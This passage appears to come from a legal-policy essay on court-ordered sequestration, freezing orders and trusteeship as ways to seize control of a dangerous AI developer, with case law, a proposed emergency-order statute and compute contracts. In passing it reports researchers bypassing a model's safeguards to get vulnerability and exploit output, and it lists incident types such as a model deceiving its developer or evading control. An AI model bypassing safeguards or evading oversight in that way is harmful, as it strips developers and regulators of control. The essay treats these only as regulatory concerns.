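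The advantage of having a receiver became clearer in the Irish High Court's decision in *Larkins v. N.U.M.* (1985). Barrington J rejected the sequestrators' claim to the money in Dublin because sequestration was in effect a punishment, and Irish courts do not enforce another country's punishments. He accepted that the receivership had independent grounds and was not just a way to avoid that rule. But the receiver's appointment was temporary and the union opposed handing over the money, so the judge kept it frozen in the Irish bank until the union had permanent trustees.

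Most of the money the union had sent to Dublin returned to Britain in July 1985. The Press' *Miners’ millions returned* (1985) put the sum at £2,542,816, out of more than £2.7 million. The Irish court ordered the transfer at the union's request, with the receiver's approval. The receiver kept control of the money, and the sequestration continued. Lawyers said the union's leaders would have to apologise to the High Court and promise not to defy its orders again to end it.

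By then the strike had been over for four months. Learning on Screen's *NUM vote to apologise to retrieve funds* (1985) describes a report from that October, a year after the sequestration began, about the union executive's vote on whether its leader should apologise. The sequestration had put lasting pressure on the union but had not made it obey when the order mattered most.

Sequestration can move faster when the assets are still in the country. In February 1986 a judge found the print union SOGAT guilty of "flagrant" contempt for continuing to boycott Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, sequestrators expected to start seizing the union's assets the next day.

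An AI developer can copy its weights abroad much faster than a union can move its bank accounts. If a foreign court took Barrington J's view, it might freeze the copies but refuse to give them to an English sequestrator. A safety statute could reduce this risk by presenting the takeover as public protection rather than punishment, though foreign courts would probably look at the statute's effect as well as its wording.

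### Directors and the Shri Lal Mahal case

Executives are easier to find than model weights, and courts can act against them personally. Under the old rule 81.20, a writ against a company could extend to the property of any director or other officer. The present Part 81 has no such provision but, according to Shepherd, directors are still personally liable for contempt if they wilfully fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the company from breaking an order.

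Leggatt (2017), in *Touton Far East PTE Ltd v Shri Lal Mahal Ltd & Ors*, applied these principles to an Indian rice exporter. A worldwide freezing order required the company to disclose its assets and report any disposal worth more than $20,000. The company never filed the required affidavit and withheld details of its assets. The claimant's investigators also found three unreported shipments of rice to Australia.

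After finding the company in contempt, Leggatt gave it a week to reconsider. Its lawyers withdrew from the case, and it did nothing to comply. He then allowed a writ of sequestration against the company, even though the writ had force only within the court's jurisdiction and there was no evidence the company had assets there. He thought the writ would still mean something and that the court could not ignore deliberate disobedience.

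Leggatt also considered whether six individuals were in contempt. For each, he needed proof that the company had broken the order, that the person knew about it, and that the person was responsible as a director in law or in practice. Prem Garg had resigned as a director in 2015, but the company's website still called him its managing director, and he was plainly in charge. He received 18 months in prison. Four others received six to nine months, including the former company secretary, who had signed a false statement about the assets. Garg's son had also resigned as a director, and Leggatt cleared him because the main evidence of his involvement was that people had seen him at the offices.

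Leggatt refused writs against the individuals' own property. The individuals had no known assets in the United Kingdom, and he thought the writs would add nothing to the prison sentences. The company had no known assets there either, but a company cannot go to prison, which may explain why he treated it differently.

The same approach would stop the head of an AI developer from avoiding responsibility by resigning from the board while still running the company. It would be less useful against an engineer who kept a forbidden model running on someone else's instructions, because only someone in a director's role can be liable as a director. Prison sentences would also have little immediate effect on executives who stayed abroad, as the defendants in this case did.

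### Using the process against an AI developer

The Attorney-General told MPs in 1984 that a court orders sequestration only when it is satisfied that the defendant has the money to meet the order. Shri Lal Mahal suggests that judges are not always so strict, but the defendant need not be short of money. The purpose of sequestration for contempt is closer to a safety regulator's than the purpose of Scots bankruptcy is, since the court returns any remaining property once the defendant has purged the contempt and paid the costs.

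The need for an earlier order is a serious limitation. A developer could break a statutory safety duty and cause great harm without being in contempt, because no judge had yet ordered it to do anything. Even after an order, vague wording would make disobedience hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. If the order was to "operate the model safely", experts would argue about what counted as safe. It would be much easier to prove a breach of an order to stop serving a named model by noon on Friday and give an inspector its activity logs since 1 June.

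Undertakings could shorten the process. A developer under investigation might promise the court that it would not release a model before outside testers had finished their work. If it broke that promise, the regulator could go straight to contempt proceedings. Shepherd warns that a court may decline to enforce an undertaking through contempt proceedings unless the person who gave it has signed a statement acknowledging the consequences of breaking it. A regulator should therefore get that signature when it accepts the promise.

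A developer can comply late by restarting safety tests or restoring an inspector's access, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Sequestering its property after such a release would punish the developer without undoing the harm. Sequestration might still be worthwhile if the order also covered steps the developer could still take, such as withdrawing its own copies or helping to trace the others.

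A long sequestration could also create dangers if it left the developer unable to pay for security or for the staff who monitor its models. In December 1985 an MP asked the government to make courts release enough money for the daily running costs of organisations in contempt. The Solicitor-General refused, saying that such organisations should obey the courts or purge their contempt (Hansard, 1985). That answer may be reasonable for a trade union, but the public could suffer if an AI developer stopped guarding its weights. In *CH v RN* the court released money for the purpose behind its order, and a safety statute could require courts to release money for essential security and monitoring.

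## Who finds the breach, and how fast control could pass

Under the English rule, a party must first disobey a court order. A law for AI developers could instead let control pass when a developer breaches a statutory duty, or when an official finds that a model is dangerous, even if nobody is at fault. The trigger largely determines who has to prove what and how long that takes.

### Disobedience, breach of duty or danger

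Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that its model can break into the control systems of power stations, and tells nobody. If control can pass only after the developer breaches a court order, a regulator first has to learn about the problem, persuade a court to order disclosure and wait for the developer to disobey. In England it would then have to prove contempt beyond reasonable doubt. If breaching a legal duty is enough, and the law requires a report within 72 hours, the developer is in breach by Thursday and a few dated emails might prove it.

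But breach of duty is a poor measure of danger. One developer might file a late report about a harmless defect, while another reports everything on time and still has a model it cannot control. A statute could exclude the late report by requiring a serious breach, but to cover the second developer it would need a trigger that does not depend on fault.

A finding of danger would cover that developer. But danger is a prediction on which experts may disagree, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. Taking property from a blameless owner is harder to justify and gives the owner a stronger claim to compensation, much as when a government takes shares.

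Whichever trigger legislators choose, regulators will depend heavily on what developers tell them. The *FRONTIER Act*, the House bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Large developers would also need a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in them, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. But the bill would not let the Department of Commerce demand documents. A trusteeship law would need to grant that power, because a regulator that cannot inspect a developer's records will struggle to prove a breach in court.

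### What the laws in force allow

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

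The California and New York laws mainly concern disclosure, and a breach leads to a fine. The *FRONTIER Act* would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports by developers, which would displace much of what the states have done.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit equals about 11 days' revenue, far more than the American state penalties. But withdrawal only removes the model from the European market, so the developer keeps the weights and could continue to run the model elsewhere.

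### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", without having to show that the developer broke any rule. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

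The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons, and must apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the risk. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a position the bill would create, but does not need that official's agreement.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the finding, based only on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but if there is no time, the Secretary can skip this step by giving written reasons. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must describe the dangerous conduct, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restrictions. The Secretary can limit it to certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, so a Secretary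 worried about cyberattacks would not have to shut down everything else.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. It also binds anyone else who knows about it and helps with the forbidden activity, which would probably include a cloud company that kept running the model. A trustee who took over the model would probably count as a successor, so a suspension order would still bind the trustee. That would largely resolve the conflict between a suspension order and a trusteeship.

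Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by modifying the original weights, for example through further training or by merging them with another model. A new model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations is covered automatically only if the developer makes it after receiving the order. The Secretary would have to name an earlier one expressly. These rules make it harder to escape the order by renaming a model, although an inspector would still have to prove where the new model came from.

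The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a much lower standard than the criminal standard in English contempt cases. The Secretary can choose a hearing officer but makes the final decision on whether the order was justified.

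Courts would become involved late in the process. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a model might be out of service for 45 days without a court considering whether the evidence was good enough.

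### How long an order lasts and what disobedience costs

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing:

| Date | What happens | Days since service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect | 0 |
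| 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 |
| 10 April | The Secretary's deadline for a decision | 40 |
| 15 April | The last day for issuing a final order | 45 |
| 14 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 135 |

Up to 135 days could therefore pass before the first renewal. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals. Applying early for a hearing helps the developer a little. If it applied on 2 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 1 April, and the provisional order would lapse by 8 April unless a final order replaced it. The developer can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

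Disobeying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Anthropic's reported revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. A developer with the same revenue that committed one continuing violation would pay at most about 11% of its revenue in penalties. Over the full 135 days, it would pay up to $1.35 billion and take in about $12.2 billion.

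This comparison exaggerates the temptation to disobey, because revenue is not profit and a developer usually earns money from several models. If the forbidden model brought in less than $10 million a day, the fine alone would make running it unprofitable. Prosecutors might also count several violations on the same day, for instance if an affiliate was running the model too. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years, which would probably worry executives more than the fine. Breaking the bill's other duties carries a much smaller penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. Anthropic's revenue in that half-year averaged $1 million every 16 minutes, so it would have covered one such daily penalty in that time.

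The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and the bill requires the court to grant the request on proof that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to. American federal courts already have a form of sequestration under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which provides for a writ against the property of a party that fails to perform a specific act required by a judgment. If a judgment required a developer to hand over its activity logs and it refused, the government might be able to have its property seized. The rule fits less well when the judgment forbids something, such as running a model.

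Congress has not passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Making the government go to court first

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have allowed evaluators to work without a licence and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

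Anthropic's draft and the *FRONTIER Act* both depend on imminent catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* keeps the developer's model out of service while the developer argues its case, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave the model in service while the government argues, with the public bearing the risk in the meantime.

Getting a court order need not take long. A federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. If a bill kept that procedure and gave judges technical advisers, requiring a court order might delay the transfer of control by hours rather than weeks. The greater obstacle would be proving that a catastrophe was imminent.

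Neither proposal puts anyone else in possession of the developer's assets.

### The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already taken a model out of service within hours. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

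The government had learned about a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their technique made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

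David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave a different account. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, he wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the problem as minor.

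The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely source as the 2018 statute on export controls, which allows the Commerce Department to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used private letters to require licences for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter that ended the restrictions supports Just Security's reading. As quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it told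 Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports, including "deemed exports". Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a deemed export.

American users lost access too, although the directive did not mention them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Checking would have been especially hard where other companies had built Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig points out that those companies' foreign employees could use the model without logging in to Anthropic's service. Anyone who takes control of a running model could face the same problem, since a narrow restriction is possible only if the developer's systems can tell one user from another.

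Anthropic worked with the government for the next two weeks. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

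Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process, but that nearly all new releases would halt if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow weakness. Just Security questioned why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting it.

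The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the government had in effect started to license models without authority from Congress. Ten days before the directive, an executive order had stated that it created no licensing requirement. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but calls for disclosure, judicial review and possibly a power for Congress to override such decisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework for frontier models in October.

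The *FRONTIER Act* would require federal officials to use section 8 for any restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, but it might not prevent another directive of this kind. A weakness that revealed a few minor software flaws would hardly meet that test, and officials could say they were acting on a lesser security concern. The directive does not show how well the government could enforce such a restriction, because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening.

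### Seizing property before a hearing

A sequestration law would go further than the directive by taking assets away. In the United States, it would have to satisfy constitutional due process, and the Supreme Court worked out many of the rules for that in disputes over household goods.

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court held that Margarita Fuentes should have had a hearing before a sheriff took the stove and stereo she was buying on instalments. She had stopped paying after a disagreement about repairs, and the seller had the goods seized by filling in a form at a Florida court. The Court recognised exceptions where the seizure serves an important public interest, the need is urgent, and a government official decides that it is justified under a narrowly drawn statute. Its examples included bank failures and contaminated food.

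Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant*, the Court upheld a seizure under Louisiana's sequestration law. Sequestration there can mean holding disputed property until trial, which differs from both the Scots and English processes. Lawrence Mitchell owed $574.17 on a refrigerator and other appliances. A judge, rather than a clerk, had authorised the seizure on specific sworn facts. The seller had a security interest in the goods and had to post a bond to cover Mitchell's losses if the seizure was wrongful. Mitchell could also demand an immediate hearing, at which the seller had to prove its grounds.

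*Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) shows why the type of dispute matters. A man who accused Brian Doehr of assault obtained a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's home, which made it harder to sell or mortgage. Doehr had no prior hearing, and his accuser did not have to provide a bond or show any urgency. The Court weighed the harm to the owner, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the interests of the party seeking the attachment, and found the procedure unconstitutional. A judge can often check a debt from documents, but cannot determine who was to blame for a fight from one side's statement.

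A missed deadline for reporting an AI incident is more like Mitchell's debt, because dated records can prove it. A claim that a model is dangerous is more like the alleged assault, because it depends on contested evidence. A regulator acting on such a claim would therefore need to fit the public-emergency exception in *Fuentes*, and a court would probably want a narrow statute and a prompt hearing afterwards.

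How fast control could pass also depends on the kind of asset. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the government had seized a house in Hawaii because of a drug offence there more than four years earlier. The Court held that the owner should normally have had notice and a hearing first, partly because nobody can move or hide a house. The same argument would apply to a data centre, but it would be much weaker for model weights, which a warned developer could copy within hours.

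### Proportionality in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a developer could rely on its right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. When a measure interferes with that right, courts there ask whether its aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether the government could have used something less intrusive without unacceptably weakening the result, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the owner.

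The Supreme Court applied this test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had banned British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank because of concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the judges accepted that the aim was important but found the ban arbitrary and disproportionate. The risk came from Iran's banks in general, and the Treasury could not justify singling out this one. The bank should also have had a chance to respond before the ban took effect.

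A developer in Anthropic's position could make a similar argument if rival models had the same weakness. A regulator would need evidence that the developer's model was more dangerous than the others, or that the regulator was dealing with the others too. It would also have to explain why a suspension order was not enough, which would be easier if the developer had already disobeyed one or tried to move the weights.

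### Weighing speed against a wrongful seizure

As a rough guide, acting before a hearing is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *c* × *t*, where *p* is the chance that the model causes harm *H* before a hearing can take place, *c* is the daily cost of stopping the model, and *t* is the number of days until the hearing.

Suppose a hearing would take 10 days, the possible harm is $20 billion, and stopping all the developer's models would cost $90 million a day, or $900 million in total. At a 5% chance of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, so acting before the hearing is just worthwhile. At 1%, the expected harm is $200 million, and waiting looks better. But if the regulator could remove the danger by disabling one capability at a tenth of the cost, or $90 million, acting first would be worthwhile even at 1%. This is the same reasoning as in the third question of the proportionality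 test.

Nobody can estimate *p* very precisely, and lost revenue is only a crude measure of the harm from interrupting the business. Customers would suffer as well, and shutting down a model that defends computer networks could create new dangers. The calculation is still a reason to treat the stages of a takeover differently. Securing evidence and stopping a developer from moving its weights would disrupt the business much less than replacing its managers. A judge could authorise those first steps within hours, on sworn evidence from the regulator, with a hearing a few days later. Replacing the managers could normally wait for that hearing.

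Legislators would also have to decide who pays for a wrongful seizure. The seller in Mitchell's case had to post a bond, but a regulator could not sensibly post one large enough for a company earning $90 million a day. Unlimited liability might make the regulator too cautious to act, while no liability would leave the developer to bear the whole cost of an official's mistake. As a compromise, a public fund could pay proven losses up to a limit, or in full if officials had acted in bad faith.

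## Taking control of revenues and rented compute

A regulator that wanted to control a developer's money would probably first ask for a freezing order, which leaves the money in the developer's accounts. English courts make freezing orders far more often than sequestration orders.

### What a freezing order can do

To get a freezing order, an English claimant needs a good arguable case and some reason to think that the defendant has assets. There must also be a real risk of dissipation, meaning that the defendant would move or spend the assets without good reason and leave a judgment unpaid. The court then decides whether the order would be just and convenient. Claimants usually apply without warning the defendant.

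A safety breach may not meet these conditions. In *Convoy Collateral v Broad Idea* (2021), Lord Leggatt explained that a freezing order exists to stop a defendant from frustrating a judgment for money. A regulator that only wanted a model withdrawn would not be seeking such a judgment, so it would have to claim a fine or compensation too. It would also struggle to show a risk of dissipation by a listed company that publishes its accounts and pays its bills. Even if the regulator obtained an order, it would normally cover only the amount of the claim. A developer with $130 billion that faced a $1 billion fine would have to keep $1 billion and could spend the rest.

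An order can cover assets anywhere in the world because it binds the defendant personally. The defendant normally has to disclose what it owns. In the High Court's *Mex Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford & Ors* (2024), the judge explained that claimants need this information to serve the order on banks and others who hold the assets. The claimant had obtained a worldwide order on 20 October 2023, the day it applied, to support a case in Scotland. Thirteen months later, it was still arguing in court that one defendant and his Luxembourg company were in contempt for failing to provide the information.

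Anyone in England who knows about a freezing order must not help the defendant break it. Under the standard wording, the order generally binds third parties abroad only if a local court makes it enforceable, or if they are subject to the English court's jurisdiction, have received written notice in England and can prevent the breach.

A claimant may still be unable to recover its loss from a third party that carelessly lets frozen assets go. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), Barclays let more than £2 million leave two customers' accounts within hours of receiving freezing orders. The House of Lords held that the bank owed Customs no duty of care, so Customs could not recover the money from Barclays. A regulator that lost assets through a cloud company's carelessness might have the same problem unless a statute created such a duty.

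The most serious weakness of a freezing order against an AI developer is that the standard order lets a defendant deal with its assets in the ordinary and proper course of business. In *The Angel Bell*, an English case from around 1980, the court let a company under a freezing order repay a loan, because the order did not give the claimant priority over other creditors. An AI developer's ordinary business includes renting chips and training its next model, so a developer under a freezing order could continue to fund the dangerous work in full.

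Private claimants must normally promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, but the Supreme Court held in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) that a public authority enforcing the law, such as a regulator, does not usually have to.

### The American limit

Federal courts in the United States have less power to freeze assets. Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, a Mexican company that built toll roads, missed an interest payment on its notes in 1997. American investment funds that held some of the notes sued for about $80 million. The company was using its main remaining assets to pay other creditors, and a judge in New York ordered it to stop.

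In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge had no power to make that order. The majority reasoned that federal courts have the equitable powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789. At that time, Chancery did not freeze a debtor's assets before the creditor had won a judgment. English courts only began doing so in 1975.

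The decision concerns claims for money damages by people with no right to any particular asset. It does not prevent a freeze that supports an equitable claim, such as one for the return of illegal profits. The Court also distinguished an older tax case in which a statute had given judges wider powers. The Federal Debt Collection Procedures Act lets the government attach property before judgment for some debts, including penalties, if the debtor is hiding or moving its assets. Congress could therefore authorise a freeze after a safety breach, but it would need to do so expressly.

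### Controlling the accounts

A trustee who controls a developer's accounts decides which bills to pay. Suppose three payments are due: $50 million for salaries and security, $400 million for chips to train a new model, and $100 million to a company that one of the founders owns. Under a freezing order, the developer could make the first two payments and might argue that the third was also ordinary business. A trustee could pay for salaries and security, delay payment for the chips until somebody had checked the model, and refuse to pay the founder's company.

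The difference is just as large for incoming money. Under a freezing order, customers keep paying the developer. A trustee could instead tell them to pay into an account only the trustee controls, although a statute would have to protect customers who paid the old account before hearing of the change.

A trustee would still receive only what the customers owed. Amazon, for example, is both a customer of Anthropic and a lender to it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to the company. When these mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, so a trustee might not receive those payments.

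### Owned, leased and rented chips

Compute is harder to take over than money because developers hold it under several arrangements. If the developer owns its chips, a trustee can take them, subject to any lender's security interest. Anthropic seems to own few chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, about 3% of its revenue.

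The leasing company still owns leased equipment, and the trustee gets a right to use it for as long as somebody pays the rent. The lessee may also be a different company from the one in breach. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom. A trustee who took over only the parent company's estate would get the shares in the subsidiary and would have to use them to replace the subsidiary's directors.

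Broadcom also finances the rent by accepting up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during the agreement's "Breach Period". If a takeover counted as a breach, each $1 billion of rent would cost an extra $40 million a year in interest. A trustee could not use the $42 billion for anything else, because Broadcom never pays it out in cash.

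A cloud contract gives the developer even less, because the developer is buying a service and may never have a right to any particular machine. The provider owns or leases the chips, runs the building and controls the network. A trustee takes over the developer's right to receive the service and its duty to pay for it.

The last arrangement uses a financing vehicle, a separate company that borrows money to buy chips and leases them to the developer. The developer never owns the chips, so they never enter its estate. The vehicle's lenders typically have security over the chips and the rent, and if the rent stops they can take the chips and lease them to a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, so it would have a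 strong interest in a trustee paying the rent.

### Whether suppliers could walk away

Commercial contracts often let a supplier end the contract if its customer becomes insolvent or comes under someone else's control. Insolvency law restricts these clauses because a business has little chance of rescue if its suppliers stop supplying it immediately.

In the United Kingdom, section 233B of the Insolvency Act 1986 stops most suppliers from terminating a contract because a company has entered an insolvency procedure, or from demanding payment of old debts as a condition of continuing to supply. A supplier can still terminate if the company fails to pay for new supplies, or if a court agrees that continuing would cause the supplier hardship. The section does not apply to financial contracts, such as loans and financial leasing, so some chip leases would not be covered.

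American law gives similar protection through section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code. A bankrupt company can generally keep a contract, even if a clause ends it on bankruptcy, by making good its past defaults and showing that it can perform in future. It can also drop a contract it does not want, which leaves the supplier with a claim for damages. But section 365 does not require anyone to keep lending. Google has conditionally agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, and Amazon up to $15 billion, but both could probably stop if Anthropic went bankrupt.

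Contracts that include software or patent licences are less secure. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that some federal courts will not let a bankrupt company keep a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent if the law would prevent the company from transferring it. The appeal courts that cover Delaware and California take this view, and Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A New York bankruptcy court has let a company's own management keep such a licence where a trustee could not. Under that approach, replacing the managers could itself cause the developer to lose its licence.

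A solvent developer would get little of this protection. In the UK, section 233B applies only once a company enters one of the listed procedures. A solvent company can enter liquidation, which is on the list, but liquidation is meant to close the company down. American law lets a solvent company file for bankruptcy, but only in good faith. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware dismissed the bankruptcy of LTL Management, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary facing lawsuits over talc, because LTL was not in financial distress and could call on roughly $61.5 billion from its parent. A regulator would have even less chance of forcing bankruptcy on a developer that was paying its debts.

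A safety statute would therefore need its own rule against terminating contracts. American banking law already lets an official who takes over a failing bank enforce most of the bank's contracts, despite clauses that would end them. A similar rule for AI could bar suppliers from leaving because of the takeover, as long as the trustee paid for everything they supplied afterwards. The rule would bind American suppliers much more reliably if Congress passed it than if the UK Parliament did.

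### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's filings for its share offering show how much would depend on such a rule. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $184 million a day, twice the average for the first half of the year. The company still made an operating loss, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

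Anthropic can leave some of its contracts with its main suppliers much more easily than others. The amounts below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and from Zinner.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
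| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

A trustee who wanted to reduce Anthropic's compute could save money fairly quickly only on the SpaceXAI contracts, because under the other three contracts Anthropic owes the minimum even if it does not use the machines. The SpaceXAI contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so Anthropic would pay around $9.3 billion during the notice period. SpaceXAI could also end the contracts by giving notice.

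Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, much less than any estimate of what it has promised to spend.

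Those estimates vary because they count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), for instance, includes extra capacity that Anthropic expects to need from 2028. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the highest total.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel of seven compute contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
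| $475 billion | Purchases of cloud capacity, including the full SpaceXAI amount | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125–150 billion for the extra capacity | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | The cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the filing of 10 November, mostly for computing | EconoTimes |

An earlier figure of $518 billion came from a confidential prospectus and covered six partners over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). The $900.9 billion total best shows everything a trustee might inherit, while the $441 billion figure better shows what the trustee could not get out of. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

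### A 30-day halt

Suppose a trustee takes over Anthropic and all revenue stops for 30 days, but the company keeps paying its bills. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose about $5.5 billion of revenue. If the $70.7 billion falls due evenly over the year, compute would cost another $5.8 billion during the halt.

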